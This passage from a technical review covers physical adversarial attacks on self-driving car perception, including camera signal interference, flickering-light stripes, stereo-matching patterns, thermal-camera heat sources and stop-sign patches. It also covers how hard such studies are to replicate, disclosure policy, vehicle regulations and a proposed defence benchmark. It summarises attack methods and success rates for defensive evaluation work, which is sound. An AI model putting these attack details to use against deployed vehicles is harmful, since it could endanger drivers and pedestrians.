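An attacker can also interfere with a camera's electronics. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (Liao, Yan and colleagues, AAAI 2025) studies electromagnetic signals that disrupt the transfer of image data inside the camera. Some rows of the image are lost, the software assigns the wrong colours to others, and coloured strips appear across the image.

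Recording such images takes specialised attack equipment and a camera that saves raw data, so Liao and colleagues simulated the strips by swapping colour values in selected rows. They checked the simulation against 300 real attacked images from earlier research, which had been made by rephotographing 100 COCO pictures under three strengths of interference. They added simulated strips to the same 100 pictures, matching the number and position of the real ones, and compared how much the real and simulated strips reduced the scores of a dozen detectors.

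They found no statistically significant difference at any strength, with p-values between 0.37 and 0.95. This is a more direct check than most simulator benchmarks have, but with only a dozen detectors that vary widely, the test could easily miss a moderate error, so the result is not evidence that the effects are equal. The test also compared average scores, so errors on individual pictures could cancel out, as they did for rendered patches. It used photographs of pictures, so its result may not hold for road scenes.

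Liao and colleagues then added strips to images from BDD100K, a public driving dataset. Under the severe attack, scores for detecting vehicles fell by 59% on city streets and 71% on motorways. The team suggests that the attack does more harm in simple scenes. However, the attacked and unattacked groups contained different pictures, which may account for part of the difference.

The simulation's moderate level may also be too harsh. It used the paper's range of 7 to 12 strips for the real moderate attack, but the paper also gives an average of 6, which falls outside that range, so at least one figure is wrong. Liao and colleagues tested no defences and leave mitigation and combinations of sensors to future work.

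### Effects that stored images cannot represent

Researchers can draw coloured strips onto a single existing photograph, but they can't reproduce other attacks this way because those attacks depend on how the sensor captures or combines images.

Many cameras record an image row by row, so a light that flickers too quickly for people to see can brighten some rows more than others and leave stripes across the picture. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) introduces GhostStripe, an attack that coordinates this flicker with the camera and the car's movement. In tests with real equipment, it caused the same kind of sign recognition error in up to 94% of the frames recorded while the car passed the sign.

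GhostStripe's stripes depend on the camera's exposure time, which is already fixed in a stored image. High dynamic range (HDR) cameras, which are common in cars, often combine several exposures to capture both bright and dark areas, so the GhostStripe result may not apply to them. AutoSens, which organises conferences on vehicle sensors, says a longer exposure can suppress flicker but blurs moving objects. A setting that weakens the attack could therefore make an ordinary sign harder to read, so a test would have to measure both effects on the camera itself.

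Stereo cameras have a different weakness. They find the same point in the left and right images and calculate its distance from the shift between them:

Z = f · B / s

Z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the cameras and s the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 20 centimetres, a shift of 10 pixels means the object is 20 metres away. On a striped surface, the software may match a stripe in one image with the neighbouring stripe in the other. If the stripes are 5 pixels apart, it may measure a shift of 15 pixels and calculate a distance of 13.3 metres, or measure 5 pixels and calculate 40 metres.

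*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots* (University of Florida, 2026) describes tests of this weakness on several sensors, conventional algorithms and neural networks. The researchers projected a pattern like a checkerboard onto the back of a vehicle, which made the perception system underestimate the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger automatic braking. Ordinary fences can cause the same error, so a test needs to include everyday repeated patterns as well as deliberate ones.

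The researchers also developed defences for conventional algorithms and neural networks. For conventional algorithms, the software recognises repeated patterns and avoids choosing the wrong match. For neural networks, they modified the models. They tested the defences in simulation and with a real vehicle and sensors, but the university's announcement gives no success rates. A benchmark of single images could not test either defence, because both need a matching pair of images.

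Thermal cameras add the problem of time. Bhupathiraju and colleagues identified three ways in which a heat source can disrupt the image:

- **Contrast:** A very hot object can make the camera compress the rest of the temperature range, so a pedestrian fades into the background.
- **Calibration:** The camera regularly corrects for its own drift. If a hot object is in view during the correction, a false shape can remain after the object has gone.
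- **Reflection:** Heat reflected inside the lens can create a second image that keeps the shape of its source.

The researchers measured these effects on three cameras, then added them to images from a public thermal driving dataset to test detectors. They also drove past heat sources at up to 40 kilometres per hour. Detectors missed pedestrians in up to 100% of cases and reported false obstacles in up to 91%, some of them minutes after the attack had ended. A single image containing the false shape does not show the earlier exposure that caused it.

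The defences in the study change how the camera processes its signal. They reduced the loss of mean average precision caused by the contrast effect from 50% to 4%, and removed all the false shapes in the outdoor tests. Thermal cameras typically record 14 or 16 bits per pixel, but the software usually converts the image to 8 bits before the detector receives it. A defence that corrects the contrast before this conversion can't be tested fairly on the 8-bit images, because the conversion may already have removed the detail that the defence would recover.

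## Repeating published physical tests

When one team reports that a patch fooled a detector on the road, the result covers one print, one camera and one set of conditions. *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways to check such a result. Reproducing a study means running the original code on the original data, such as the same detector on the same photographs of a patched sign. Replicating it means collecting new data to answer the same question, which here means printing the patch again and filming it. Only replication can show whether the result holds with a new print, a new camera and different light.

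Olszewski and colleagues warn that neither a failed nor a successful replication proves whether the original result was true. In 2017 Lu and colleagues printed altered road signs and concluded that the YOLO detector was very hard to fool. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) then reported successful attacks on the same family of detectors, using a version of RP2. The earlier attack probably failed because it was weaker. Printing can also make a replication fail, since Biton and colleagues found that patches lost most of their effect when printed on paper.

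### Stop sign attacks rebuilt from their papers

The best-documented attempts to repeat physical attacks on driving systems come from three overlapping teams, mostly at UC Irvine. In *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) rebuilt stop sign attacks to test them in a simulator. Wang, Luo and colleagues also rebuilt stop sign attacks for their 2023 simulated drives. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) rebuilt them for the study of four production cars presented at NDSS in 2025.

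Both later teams contacted the original researchers, but neither could obtain code for RP2, SIB or FTE. They worked from the published descriptions, though SIB's designers sent the 2023 team their sign images. The table compares attack success rates. A trial is one combination of distance and angle for ShapeShifter and one video frame for the other attacks.

| Attack | Original paper | Shen and colleagues (simulator) | Wang, Luo and colleagues | Wang, Xie and colleagues |
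|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeShifter | 73% (11 of 15) | 80% (12 of 15) | not tested | not tested |
| RP2 | 63.5% | 66.4% | 61.0% | 60.5% |
| SIB | 60.5% | could not match it | used the original images | 84.5% |
| FTE | 98.8% | not tested | rebuilt, similar rate | 98.7% |

ShapeShifter was the only attack with official code, and its results agreed with the original ones in 14 of the 15 settings. The RP2 rates were also close to the original ones. But four researchers worked on all three studies and may have reused their own version of the attack, so the studies are not independent confirmations.

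SIB's attack success rate (ASR) was 84.5% in the NDSS team's version, compared with 60.5% in the original paper. Wang, Xie and colleagues think such gaps most likely come from different settings and training images. If a defence reduced the ASR of the rebuilt attack to 40%, the reduction would be 44.5 percentage points from the team's own undefended rate, but only 20.5 points from the published one. A team testing a defence therefore has to measure the undefended rate itself, using the same print as in the defended test.

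Wang, Luo and colleagues printed SIB's original sign images and tested them on Faster R-CNN, but did not reproduce the original result. The detector missed the sign in about 47% of frames between 40 and 45 metres, and in none at closer range. The researchers suspect that their copy of Faster R-CNN had different trained weights from the one SIB's designers attacked.

An attack can also match its published success rate on one detector and have quite different rates on others. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% for transfer attacks, and the NDSS team measured 39.1% on six other detectors. But RP2's rate rose from 18.9% to 42.6%, while FTE's fell from 89.8% to 35.7%. Because the target detectors were different, these figures show that the original rates generalise poorly but don't show that they were wrong.

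The FTE paper also reported fooling a production car, without naming the model. The rebuilt attack failed against all four cars in the NDSS study. Until the first car is identified, nobody can test whether the four cars are harder to fool or the rebuilt attack is weaker than the original.

### Patches copied from screenshots

In *Area is all you need*, Niederhut (2023) tried to replicate three attacks meant to hide people from detectors: Adversarial T-shirt, Invisibility Cloak and InvisibiliTee. He enlarged the picture of the patch in each paper's PDF, took a screenshot and had it printed on a shirt. He then filmed a person wearing each shirt two metres from the camera. None of the shirts hid the wearer from YOLOv2, YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN in any frame, so they did no better than a control shirt with a checkerboard pattern.

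Only three of these nine failures contradict a published physical result. Adversarial T-shirt had reported success rates of about 63% against YOLOv2 and 52% against Faster R-CNN, and Invisibility Cloak had reported about 50% against YOLOv2. Invisibility Cloak had also reported almost no success for its own shirt against the other two detectors. InvisibiliTee had not tested a printed version of the patch that Niederhut chose.

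Niederhut names three possible errors in his method:

- **Fidelity:** The patch may have lost detail on its way from the figure to the screenshot and the print.
- **Size and orientation:** His print of the Adversarial T-shirt patch looked smaller than the original.
- **Repetition:** He had to guess how to repeat a patch across the sleeves and panels of a shirt.

He also suspects that the figures had already lost resolution when the papers were compiled. One of his own patterns succeeded in 89% of frames, but in only 7% when he reduced the photographs to a quarter of their width. This is indirect evidence, because he shrank the photographs of the finished shirt rather than the file he sent to the printer.

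Niederhut printed one of his own patches at two sizes. The 35 by 25 centimetre print succeeded in 43% of frames, and the 25 by 19 centimetre print in 22%. Anyone repeating a published test who has to guess the print size from a photograph could therefore halve the attack's success by mistake.

### What better reporting would fix

Missing code is the most obvious obstacle. Shen and colleagues found code for only 7 of 34 papers on driving AI from security conferences, and for 1 of 12 on sensor attacks. More than half of the papers from computer vision and machine learning conferences had code. Half of the security papers on attacking speech recognition also had code, which suggests that security researchers are willing to share it. Shen and colleagues think code is rarer for driving AI because sensor attacks usually need special hardware. They recommend publishing circuit diagrams, parts lists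 and detailed procedures, as Shin and colleagues did for a lidar spoofer that another group later rebuilt and extended.

Published code often fails to run. Olszewski and colleagues examined 744 machine learning papers from leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. Of these papers, 60% had no code, and 56% of the code they found did not run. They spent at most an hour fixing each program, so someone who spent longer might get more of them to run. But they had chosen machine learning partly because it needs little special equipment, so physical attacks are probably harder to repeat than these figures suggest.

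To repeat a physical attack, a team also needs the full-resolution print file, the printed dimensions, and details of the printer, ink and material. *PhysPatch* names its printer, an Epson L18050. Wang, Luo and colleagues describe joining several large sheets of paper to make a full-size stop sign. Recording such details takes little effort and saves the next team from guessing.

Cameras vary as much as printers. Shen and colleagues filmed with an iPhone 11, Wang, Luo and colleagues with an iPhone 12 Pro Max, and Niederhut with a Google Pixel 7. Phones adjust exposure and colour automatically, so knowing the model is not enough to reproduce the image. Researchers could lock the exposure and report the settings. If they also published the original frames, others could at least run new detectors and defences on the same recordings.

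The detector needs the same care, because two models called Faster R-CNN can have different weights. Publishing the exact weights would have let Wang, Luo and colleagues test their explanation for SIB's failure. Even with the weights, old software can be a problem. Niederhut had to abandon a third pattern of his own because he could not build the Faster R-CNN code with the software his graphics card supported.

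### What reporting would not fix

Even with a complete description of a test, researchers cannot reproduce the weather. Two afternoons with the same light-meter reading can differ in the sun's angle, the shadows and the reflections from nearby surfaces. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test in which a pedestrian wore an A4 paper patch on the chest and was filmed from inside a vehicle. The equipment is easy to copy, but the researchers acknowledge that they could not strictly control all the outdoor conditions.

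Some researchers respond by giving up part of the physical test. Lian and colleagues chose simulation partly because physical experiments are slow and hard to control. Yuan and Zhang's reconstructed scenes also make tests easier to repeat, as do the screens and cardboard figures in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*. But each method leaves out a source of error, such as ink or sunlight, that a replication should include. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest testing in an indoor hall with controlled lighting. They know of no study of driving security that has used one, however, and doubt whether it would represent outdoor conditions.

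A production car can change between two tests. Wang, Xie and colleagues told the makers of all four cars about their results. If the maker of the vulnerable car fixes the problem, a replication should fail even though the original result was correct. If both tests report the car's software version, readers can explain the difference, but a later team may be unable to install the old software.

Cost limits who can try to replicate a published test. Shen and colleagues put the price of a research-grade autonomous vehicle at about $250,000, not counting the test site and engineering work. The NDSS team kept costs down by borrowing or renting ordinary cars.

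Test sites also restrict speed. Shen and colleagues needed a permit to reserve a dead-end road, where they drove at 10 miles per hour, and the NDSS team's rooftop had a speed limit of 5. In simulations by Shen and colleagues, one attack made the car run the stop sign every time at 10 miles per hour with two of three versions of the driving software, but the car always stopped at 15 miles per hour and above. A team that can only test at low speed could replicate such a result and still learn little about ordinary roads.

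Some of the information needed to repeat a test exists but is confidential. The NDSS team withheld the identities of its cars, partly because of an agreement with the manufacturers. Unless such an agreement has an end date, nobody else can ever repeat the test on the same model.

### Three drives or fifty-nine

The NDSS team made three drives for each of its 30 combinations of sign pattern and car. The two earlier tests on production cars that it cites ran each attack only once. But three failures are weak evidence that an attack does not work. If its true success rate is p and the drives are independent, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with those failures, at a one-sided 95% confidence limit, is:

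p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Drives without a success | True success rate could be as high as | Drives needed for 30 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 30 |
| 3 | 63% | 90 |
| 10 | 26% | 300 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 900 |
| 59 | just under 5% | 1,770 |

By the same calculation, three successes out of three, as in two of the combinations, are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%. To have 95% confidence that all 30 limits hold at once, a team would need 125 drives per combination, or 3,750 in total.

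Wang, Xie and colleagues argue that they cannot calculate statistical significance for a single combination because all three runs gave the same result, so the variance is zero. This applies to methods that divide by the standard deviation, but the limits above can be calculated without the variance. They also argue that each drive gives the detector several chances to succeed or fail, and that they saw no variation. But on a car with sign memory, the display would have hidden most of any variation.

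The overall conclusion is much better supported than the result for any one combination. An attack with the 51.6% success rate reported in earlier papers would fail three times in a row 11% of the time, so three failures for one combination prove little. But if all 30 combinations had that success rate, it would be almost impossible for 28 of them to fail every time.

More drives would take long enough for the light to change. The team needed over two hours for three drives past each of 14 signs, two of them unaltered, and estimated that 30 drives past each would take at least ten hours, by which time the light would have changed completely. Even at the faster pace in that estimate, 42 drives an hour, 1,770 drives would take about 42 hours, or 14 sunny afternoons if the team kept to its window between 1 and 4 pm. The extra drives would reduce the uncertainty from chance but add differences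 between days. Recording the date and light for each drive would let the team compare results across days, which matters because an attack that works only on some afternoons is still a threat.

### Hundreds of frames from one drive

Frames from the same video are not independent observations. Niederhut took about 200 frames from each six-second video and calculated confidence intervals as if the frames were independent. Wang, Luo and colleagues recorded all their frames for each distance range in a single video.

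As in the simulated drives, neighbouring frames are so alike that an error in one tends to recur in the next. If any two frames from a drive have a correlation of ρ, then n frames carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

effective sample = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

If the correlation between frames is 0.1, 200 frames give about as much information as 10 independent observations, and if it is 0.5, they give about as much as two. Niederhut's 43% success rate would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points if the frames were independent, but about 31 points with a correlation of 0.1. Filming at a higher frame rate would hardly help, because the effective sample size can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 10 for a correlation of 0.1.

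The real correlation between frames is unknown, and estimating it takes several drives, so that researchers can compare the variation within a drive with the variation between drives. Individual frames still show at which distances an attack works. But when testing whether the car will miss the sign, each whole approach to the sign counts as one trial.

Drives can also be dependent on one another. Fifty-nine drives past one printed sign on one afternoon would give a good estimate for that print in that light, but little information about a second print or a cloudy day. Spreading the same number of drives over several prints, days and positions would give a more useful average. Shen and colleagues did part of this by recording 20 physical drives with the sign in different places. The same problem applies to human subjects, and Niederhut points out that his were a convenience sample of colleagues.

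### Whether to publish attacks

Researchers could reduce many of these difficulties by publishing their code and print files. Defenders could then test against the original attack instead of an approximation that may be 24 points stronger. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), which introduces an attack on traffic sign recognition, commits to open sharing and argues that the benefits to society far outweigh the risks.

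The argument against publishing a print file is that it lets anyone with a printer use the attack. Drivers cannot repair the detector in their own cars, and the manufacturer may take months to fix it. Withholding the file gives limited protection if the paper explains the method, but a skilled attacker would still have to rebuild the attack, which the UC Irvine teams found hard even with help from its designers.

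How much harm a file could do depends on whether it works on cars in use. Most of the NDSS team's patterns fooled none of the cars tested, so publishing them would help researchers more than attackers. The two patterns that did work are more dangerous, especially if published with the name of the car they fool. It therefore makes sense to decide separately whether to publish each item. Code and patterns for research models can usually be published, but a pattern known to fool a particular car can wait until the maker has had time to fix the flaw.

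Recent papers differ in how much they release. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), which describes an attack by pedestrians working together to fool a car, comes with public code and data. *SoK*, a 2025 review of sensor attacks, shares its attack graphs and proof-of-concept code, but its authors say they release nothing that could be directly misused against deployed systems.

Conferences increasingly require authors to justify withholding material. USENIX, which runs one of the leading security conferences, made sharing material a condition of acceptance for 2026, with exceptions for reasons such as licences, confidentiality agreements and ethics. For the same year, ACM CCS, another leading conference, lists the risks of releasing adversarial methods among the possible justifications. According to secartifacts' *Submission instructions*, sharing is optional at VehicleSec, a smaller conference on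 vehicle security, but reviewers can ask for the material and reject the paper if they find the reason for withholding it unconvincing.

USENIX also describes ways to share sensitive material with restricted access. Authors can deposit it in a permanent archive such as Zenodo and approve each request for access, while publishing everything else. They can also submit it for confidential review, even if it is under embargo. Reviewers can then check that the code runs and produces the published figures, but they are unlikely to repeat the physical test with a printed sign and a car. For a physical attack, a research team could also lend the printed object to another laboratory, which would remove differences in printing and keep the file private.

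The benefit of such reviews is less clear. Olszewski and colleagues found no significant change in code availability after the first of these conferences introduced reviews in 2020, although code that had passed review worked more often. Their data end in 2022, before the stricter rules. Mirkovic and Balenson (2026), in *Position Paper*, say that reviews have since improved availability and quality, but not reuse. They propose "living artifacts", which run on shared public infrastructure and which other researchers can extend in new versions. This would suit the software side of an attack, including the detector that Niederhut could not build. Someone would still have to maintain the printed sign, the car and the road, and pay for their use.

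## What a physically grounded benchmark would contain

Complete records and shared print files would let another laboratory repeat a single test. To compare defences, laboratories must also agree on the driving task, the attacks, the road conditions and the score. The table shows whether nine existing benchmarks and studies meet seven of the requirements for such a comparison.

| Benchmark or study | Driving task | Defences | Adaptive attacks | Printed objects | Matched captures | Several sensors | Closed loop |
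|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APRICOT | None | Patch detectors, anomaly checks | No | 60 patches | No | No | No |
| REAP | Signs | Adversarial training | Yes | For checking only | 44 pairs | No | No |
| CARLA-GEAR | Street scenes | Four | No | No | No | Two cameras | No |
| PADetBench | Cars, people, signs | None | No | No | No | No | No |
| APDE | Pedestrians | 11 | Yes | 540 frames | No | No | No |
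| AdvScene | Signs, in part | None | No | Seven scenes | About 2,100 | No | No |
| Stop sign runs by Wang and colleagues | Stopping | None | No | Full-size signs | No | No | Simulated |
| OpenPilot runs by Chen and colleagues | Following, lane keeping | Safety measures | No | No | No | Assumed | Simulated |
| Agents attacked by Wong and colleagues | Route driving | Built-in rules | No | No | No | Camera and GPS | Simulated |

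Existing studies have between them met almost every requirement, but none has met the right combination. The closed-loop studies do not test attacks designed to defeat a defence, and the largest set of matched captures includes no defences. None of these tests can therefore measure how much a defence helps a moving car against a printed patch.

An eighth requirement is open materials. APRICOT, REAP, CARLA-GEAR, PADetBench and APDE have public images or code, but a laboratory that wants a physical object still has to print its own.

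Yuan and Zhang's shorter comparison uses three criteria: a real scene, control over the viewpoint, and attacks that behave as they would when printed. They group REAP with the benchmarks made from real photographs, although only its streets, not its patches, come from photographs. These criteria are suited to measuring attacks, but a benchmark for defences also has to measure the defence's own mistakes and test it against an attacker who knows about it.

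### What current rules require

Carmakers would have a strong reason to run such a test if regulators demanded one, but none of the main standards and regulations prescribes a fixed adversarial test of perception.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough, for example when a camera can't read a sign against low sun. It excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers list what an attacker might do to the vehicle's electronics, rate the risks and choose a response, but the standard doesn't prescribe any particular technology. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, describes how to build and document the safety evidence for AI components. All three set out a process and leave the choice of tests to the manufacturer.

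A stop sign with an adversarial patch doesn't fit neatly into either of the first two. ISO 21448 excludes it because the attack is deliberate, but the attacker never touches the electronics that cybersecurity engineers usually start from. NIST AI 100-2, a report from the US standards agency, covers such attacks. It names and classifies attacks on AI systems and their mitigations, which is useful for writing attacker rules, but it doesn't provide a test procedure.

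UN Regulation No. 155 is binding in the countries that apply it. It requires manufacturers to run a cybersecurity management system and to test their security measures sufficiently before a vehicle is approved, but it does not specify how. In June 2019 a co-chair of the group that drafted it told a UN working party that the group did not aim to specify technical solutions or list all risks, according to session reports on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

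The newest rules, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, apply to self-driving cars and belong to separate international agreements. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted both on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries concerned six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

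UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as a shared method for validating vehicles. The method is an argument rather than a common test. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer must submit a safety case, a set of claims with supporting evidence, to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An authority or assessor then reviews it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said in March that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring on the road than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

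The comparison with a human driver could matter a good deal for patches. A careful driver stops at a stop sign with a few stickers on it, so a car that drives past one does worse than the driver it must match. A manufacturer may not have to examine that situation, depending on what the safety case covers and what the reviewer asks about.

Benchmark results could serve as evidence without a change in the law. The global regulation requires validation through virtual, track and real-world tests, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* lists frameworks for judging the credibility of simulations as a subject of the accompanying guidance. A matched capture provides direct evidence on whether a simulation is credible.

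Practice may still differ between countries. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, asked whether the draft's requirements and test procedures were feasible and would improve safety. Countries that signed the underlying agreement are expected to start bringing the rules into national law, but can decline if they explain why.

Incident reports might not fill the gap either. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal to make manufacturers report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit, one of the car's computers. A sticker deceives the camera without compromising any computer, so a manufacturer could conclude that this category does not cover sticker attacks.

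### Standard dummies and an earlier defence programme

Regulators and consumer groups already know how to standardise physical tests of perception. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, tests automatic braking by driving cars towards soft dummy vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. The ISO 19206 series specifies the size and shape of such targets and how they should appear to cameras, radar and other sensors, so test tracks can compare results even if their targets come from different suppliers. A benchmark needs a similar specification for signs with adversarial patches.

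New test objects also go through checks before they count towards a rating. A current example is EvaRID, a model of a woman's body for assessing car seats. Researchers have compared its neck response with data from female volunteers, but GlobalAutoRegs reports that it will go through more repeatability and reproducibility tests before Euro NCAP decides, by early 2027, whether to introduce it from 2029. Adversarial patches have not had comparable checks, although a patch is far cheaper to make and measure than a dummy.

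The closest precedent for the software side is GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran in the early 2020s. Its teams developed Armory, a platform that runs attacks and defences in a fixed software environment and included patches in simulated CARLA street scenes. APRICOT came from the same programme. GARD had separate teams evaluate the defences, so developers were not the only ones testing their own work. A physical benchmark could also use separate evaluators, but it would have to add printed attacks, a real camera and a real car.

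### Rules for the attacker

A physical benchmark has to limit the size of the object an attacker may use, whereas RobustBench limits how far an attacker may change each pixel. For hiding attacks on a stop sign, the organisers could reuse the two sizes from REAP, either one patch of 10 by 10 inches or two patches of 10 by 20 inches. For appearing attacks, they could allow a flat board of one square metre beside the road. These and the other figures proposed below are starting values that a pilot study would have to adjust.

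Stealth works better as a requirement for including an attack in the benchmark than as part of the score. If a patch is meant to hide a stop sign from the car, people should still recognise it as a stop sign. If a picture is meant to make the car detect a sign that isn't there, most people should not mistake the picture for a real sign, because otherwise the test would measure how cars respond to forgeries.

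The benchmark should test each defence against attackers with two levels of knowledge. The first attacker knows the detector completely but knows nothing about the defence. The second also has the defence's code, the tracker's settings and any rules that can overrule the network. Wong and colleagues recommend that future threat models include the rest of the driving software in this way.

The second level requires new patches for every defence, which the organisers could obtain in an adaptive round:

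1. **Freeze the defence.** Its developers submit the code, weights and settings, and can't change them afterwards.
2. **Invite attacks.** Independent teams receive everything submitted, a fixed computing budget and eight weeks.
3. **Print the best.** The organisers run all the entries digitally and print the three strongest, because the best patch on screen may not be the best on paper.
4. **Score the worst case.** The defence's result is its result against whichever patch does the most damage, including the standard ones.

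The last rule prevents a weak attack from making the defence look better than it is. If a defence fails in 30% of drives against the standard patch and 10% against the adaptive one, its score is 30%, and the adaptive teams need to develop a stronger attack.

Unlike RobustBench, a physical benchmark could accept randomised defences, since it has to repeat every drive anyway. Attackers would need to average over the defence's randomness when computing a patch, and the organisers would use a new random seed for each run.

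### A print that another laboratory can match

The organisers should use a reference print, not the digital file, as the colour standard. They would measure the print's colours with a spectrophotometer, which records how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength, and compare all other copies with it. The printing errors that Shrestha and colleagues measured were so large that a strict tolerance against the file would reject nearly every print. The limit for differences from the reference print could be a median of 2 and a maximum of 5 on the CIEDE2000 scale.

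To check these limits, the pilot study could print copies with deliberate colour errors of 2, 5 and 10 and find the error at which the detector's results begin to change. Colour may matter less than sharpness, as it did in Shao's digital tests, so each print should also carry a strip of fine black and white lines in its margin. The laboratory would measure the strip to check sharpness and then trim it off.

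The benchmark should also specify the material. Real road signs have a retroreflective surface that sends headlight beams back towards the car. At night, a paper patch on one looks like a dark rectangle, whatever its pattern. Sunlight also fades ink, so the laboratory should remeasure each print at the start of every test day.

### Distances, light and controls

The test has to cover the distances at which a detection can still change the outcome. A car needs this distance to stop:

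d = v · t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay between recording an image and braking, and a is the deceleration. The table gives the braking distance for the two decelerations that Wang and colleagues used in their simulations, and the distance that any delay adds.

| Speed | Braking at 6 m/s² | Braking at 3.4 m/s² | Added by each 0.1 s of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10.4 m | 18.4 m | 1.1 m |
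| 35 mph | 20.4 m | 36.0 m | 1.6 m |

A car that brakes gently from 35 miles per hour must detect a stop sign more than 36 metres before the line to stop in time. The benchmark should therefore score detections from 36 metres out to the distance at which the detector begins to find an ordinary sign reliably, which is also the outer limit for the SysAdv patches. If the detector finds ordinary signs reliably only from 30 metres, the car fails even without an attacker, and the organisers should report that failure separately and exclude it from the attack success rate.

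Describing the lighting takes more than one number. Laboratories could measure the brightness at the sign, the colour of the light and the direction of the sun. They could test under high sun, low sun and headlights at night. Coloured light is especially important to test because it caused the largest gap between printed and digital patches in the experiments by Schack and colleagues.

Each session needs an unpatched sign and a sign with a random pattern of the same size and similar colours as the adversarial patch. The random pattern separates the effect of the attack from the effect of covering part of the sign. For an appearing attack, the equivalent controls are a blank board and a board with a random pattern.

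The last control is the undefended system, which takes almost no extra work to test when the software is open. The car can record its raw images while a computer runs the detector on each frame twice, with and without the defence. Both versions then process the same images of the print, so any difference between their results comes from the defence. In a closed-loop test, only one version can control the car, so the comparison has to use separate drives. Alternating the two versions during the day keeps a change in the light from favouring either.

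Raw recordings also allow tests of defences that work on sensor data before its conversion to 8-bit images. If a car has several sensors, their recordings should share a common clock so that researchers can see when two sensors fail at the same time.

### Scores for the detector and the car

At the component level, the benchmark should report the share of missed frames in each distance range and the longest run of misses, because a single average over the whole approach was a poor predictor of whether the car stopped. At the system level, each trial is one approach. A hiding attack succeeds if the car passes the stop line without stopping, and an appearing attack succeeds if the car brakes for a sign that isn't there.

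The main score could then be the benefit that survives an adaptive attack:

robust benefit = ASR without the defence − the higher of the two ASRs with the defence (standard or adaptive patch)

Suppose a patch succeeds in 80% of approaches without a defence and 10% with it, but an adaptive patch, designed with knowledge of the defence, succeeds in 45%. The defence has a benefit of 70 percentage points against an attacker who doesn't know about it, and a robust benefit of 35 points against one who does.

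A benchmark should score false alarms separately, using ordinary roads. If a car covers D kilometres without a needless stop, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/D per kilometre, at 95% confidence. Showing that a defence causes less than one needless stop per 1,000 kilometres therefore takes about 3,000 kilometres without any. Even at that limit, a car driven 15,000 kilometres a year would stop needlessly 15 times. Developers can count most of these errors by running the defence on existing road recordings, although a recording can't show whether the car behind would have hit the stopping car.

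A benchmark should measure a defence's delay on hardware that fits in a car and report the delay for the slowest 1% of frames as well as the average. If a defence usually takes 50 milliseconds but sometimes takes a second, each one-second delay would add more than 15 metres to the stopping distance at 35 miles per hour.

### When a simulated result counts

Simulation can cover conditions that would be too expensive to test on a track. But before simulated results count as evidence about printed patches, the benchmark should show that the defence helps about as much in photographs of those patches as in renders of the same views.

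A reasonable rule is that, in every range of distances, the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two benefits must lie within 10 percentage points of zero. Finding no significant difference is not enough, so Liao and colleagues' simulated camera interference would not pass on that evidence.

The rule determines how many photographs the laboratory needs. Suppose the benefits in the photograph and the render differ by one outcome in 30% of views, equally often in each direction. The margin of error is then:

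margin = 1.96 · √(0.3 / n)

With 116 independent views, the margin of error is 10 points, so the simulation passes only if the average difference is exactly zero. With 320, the margin falls to 6 points, and the simulation can pass with an average difference of up to 4. Views taken a few centimetres apart are not independent, so more views would be needed in practice.

A pass should count only for the conditions in the matched set. If a simulation agrees with photographs taken in daylight, for one camera and one type of defence, that does not show that it would agree under headlights or for a different defence. Researchers should also test the renderer on different views from those they used to adjust it, as Yuan and Zhang do in AdvScene.

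### A worked test plan

A test of one defence could use four artefacts: a small and a large hiding patch for a stop sign, and two appearing patterns for a roadside board. Each artefact would be tested in three arms, which are no defence, the defence against the artefact's standard version, and the defence against its adaptive version. With three light levels and two speeds, this makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations, or cells.

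If the attack fails in all 59 drives of a cell, its true success rate is very probably below 5%. Running 59 drives in each of the 72 cells requires 4,248 drives for a single defence, which would take 101 hours at 42 drives an hour, the faster pace in the NDSS team's estimate. To be as confident that all 72 limits hold at once, testers would need 142 drives per cell, or 10,224 in total.

Most of those drives would be wasted. The undefended car should fail often, which takes far fewer than 59 drives to establish, and many of the other cells will prove harmless. Splitting the work into tiers reserves the expensive drives for cells where they can change the conclusion.

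| Tier | What the laboratory runs | Amount | What it may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | All 72 cells in a closed loop | 1,000 runs per cell | Which conditions look worst in this simulator |
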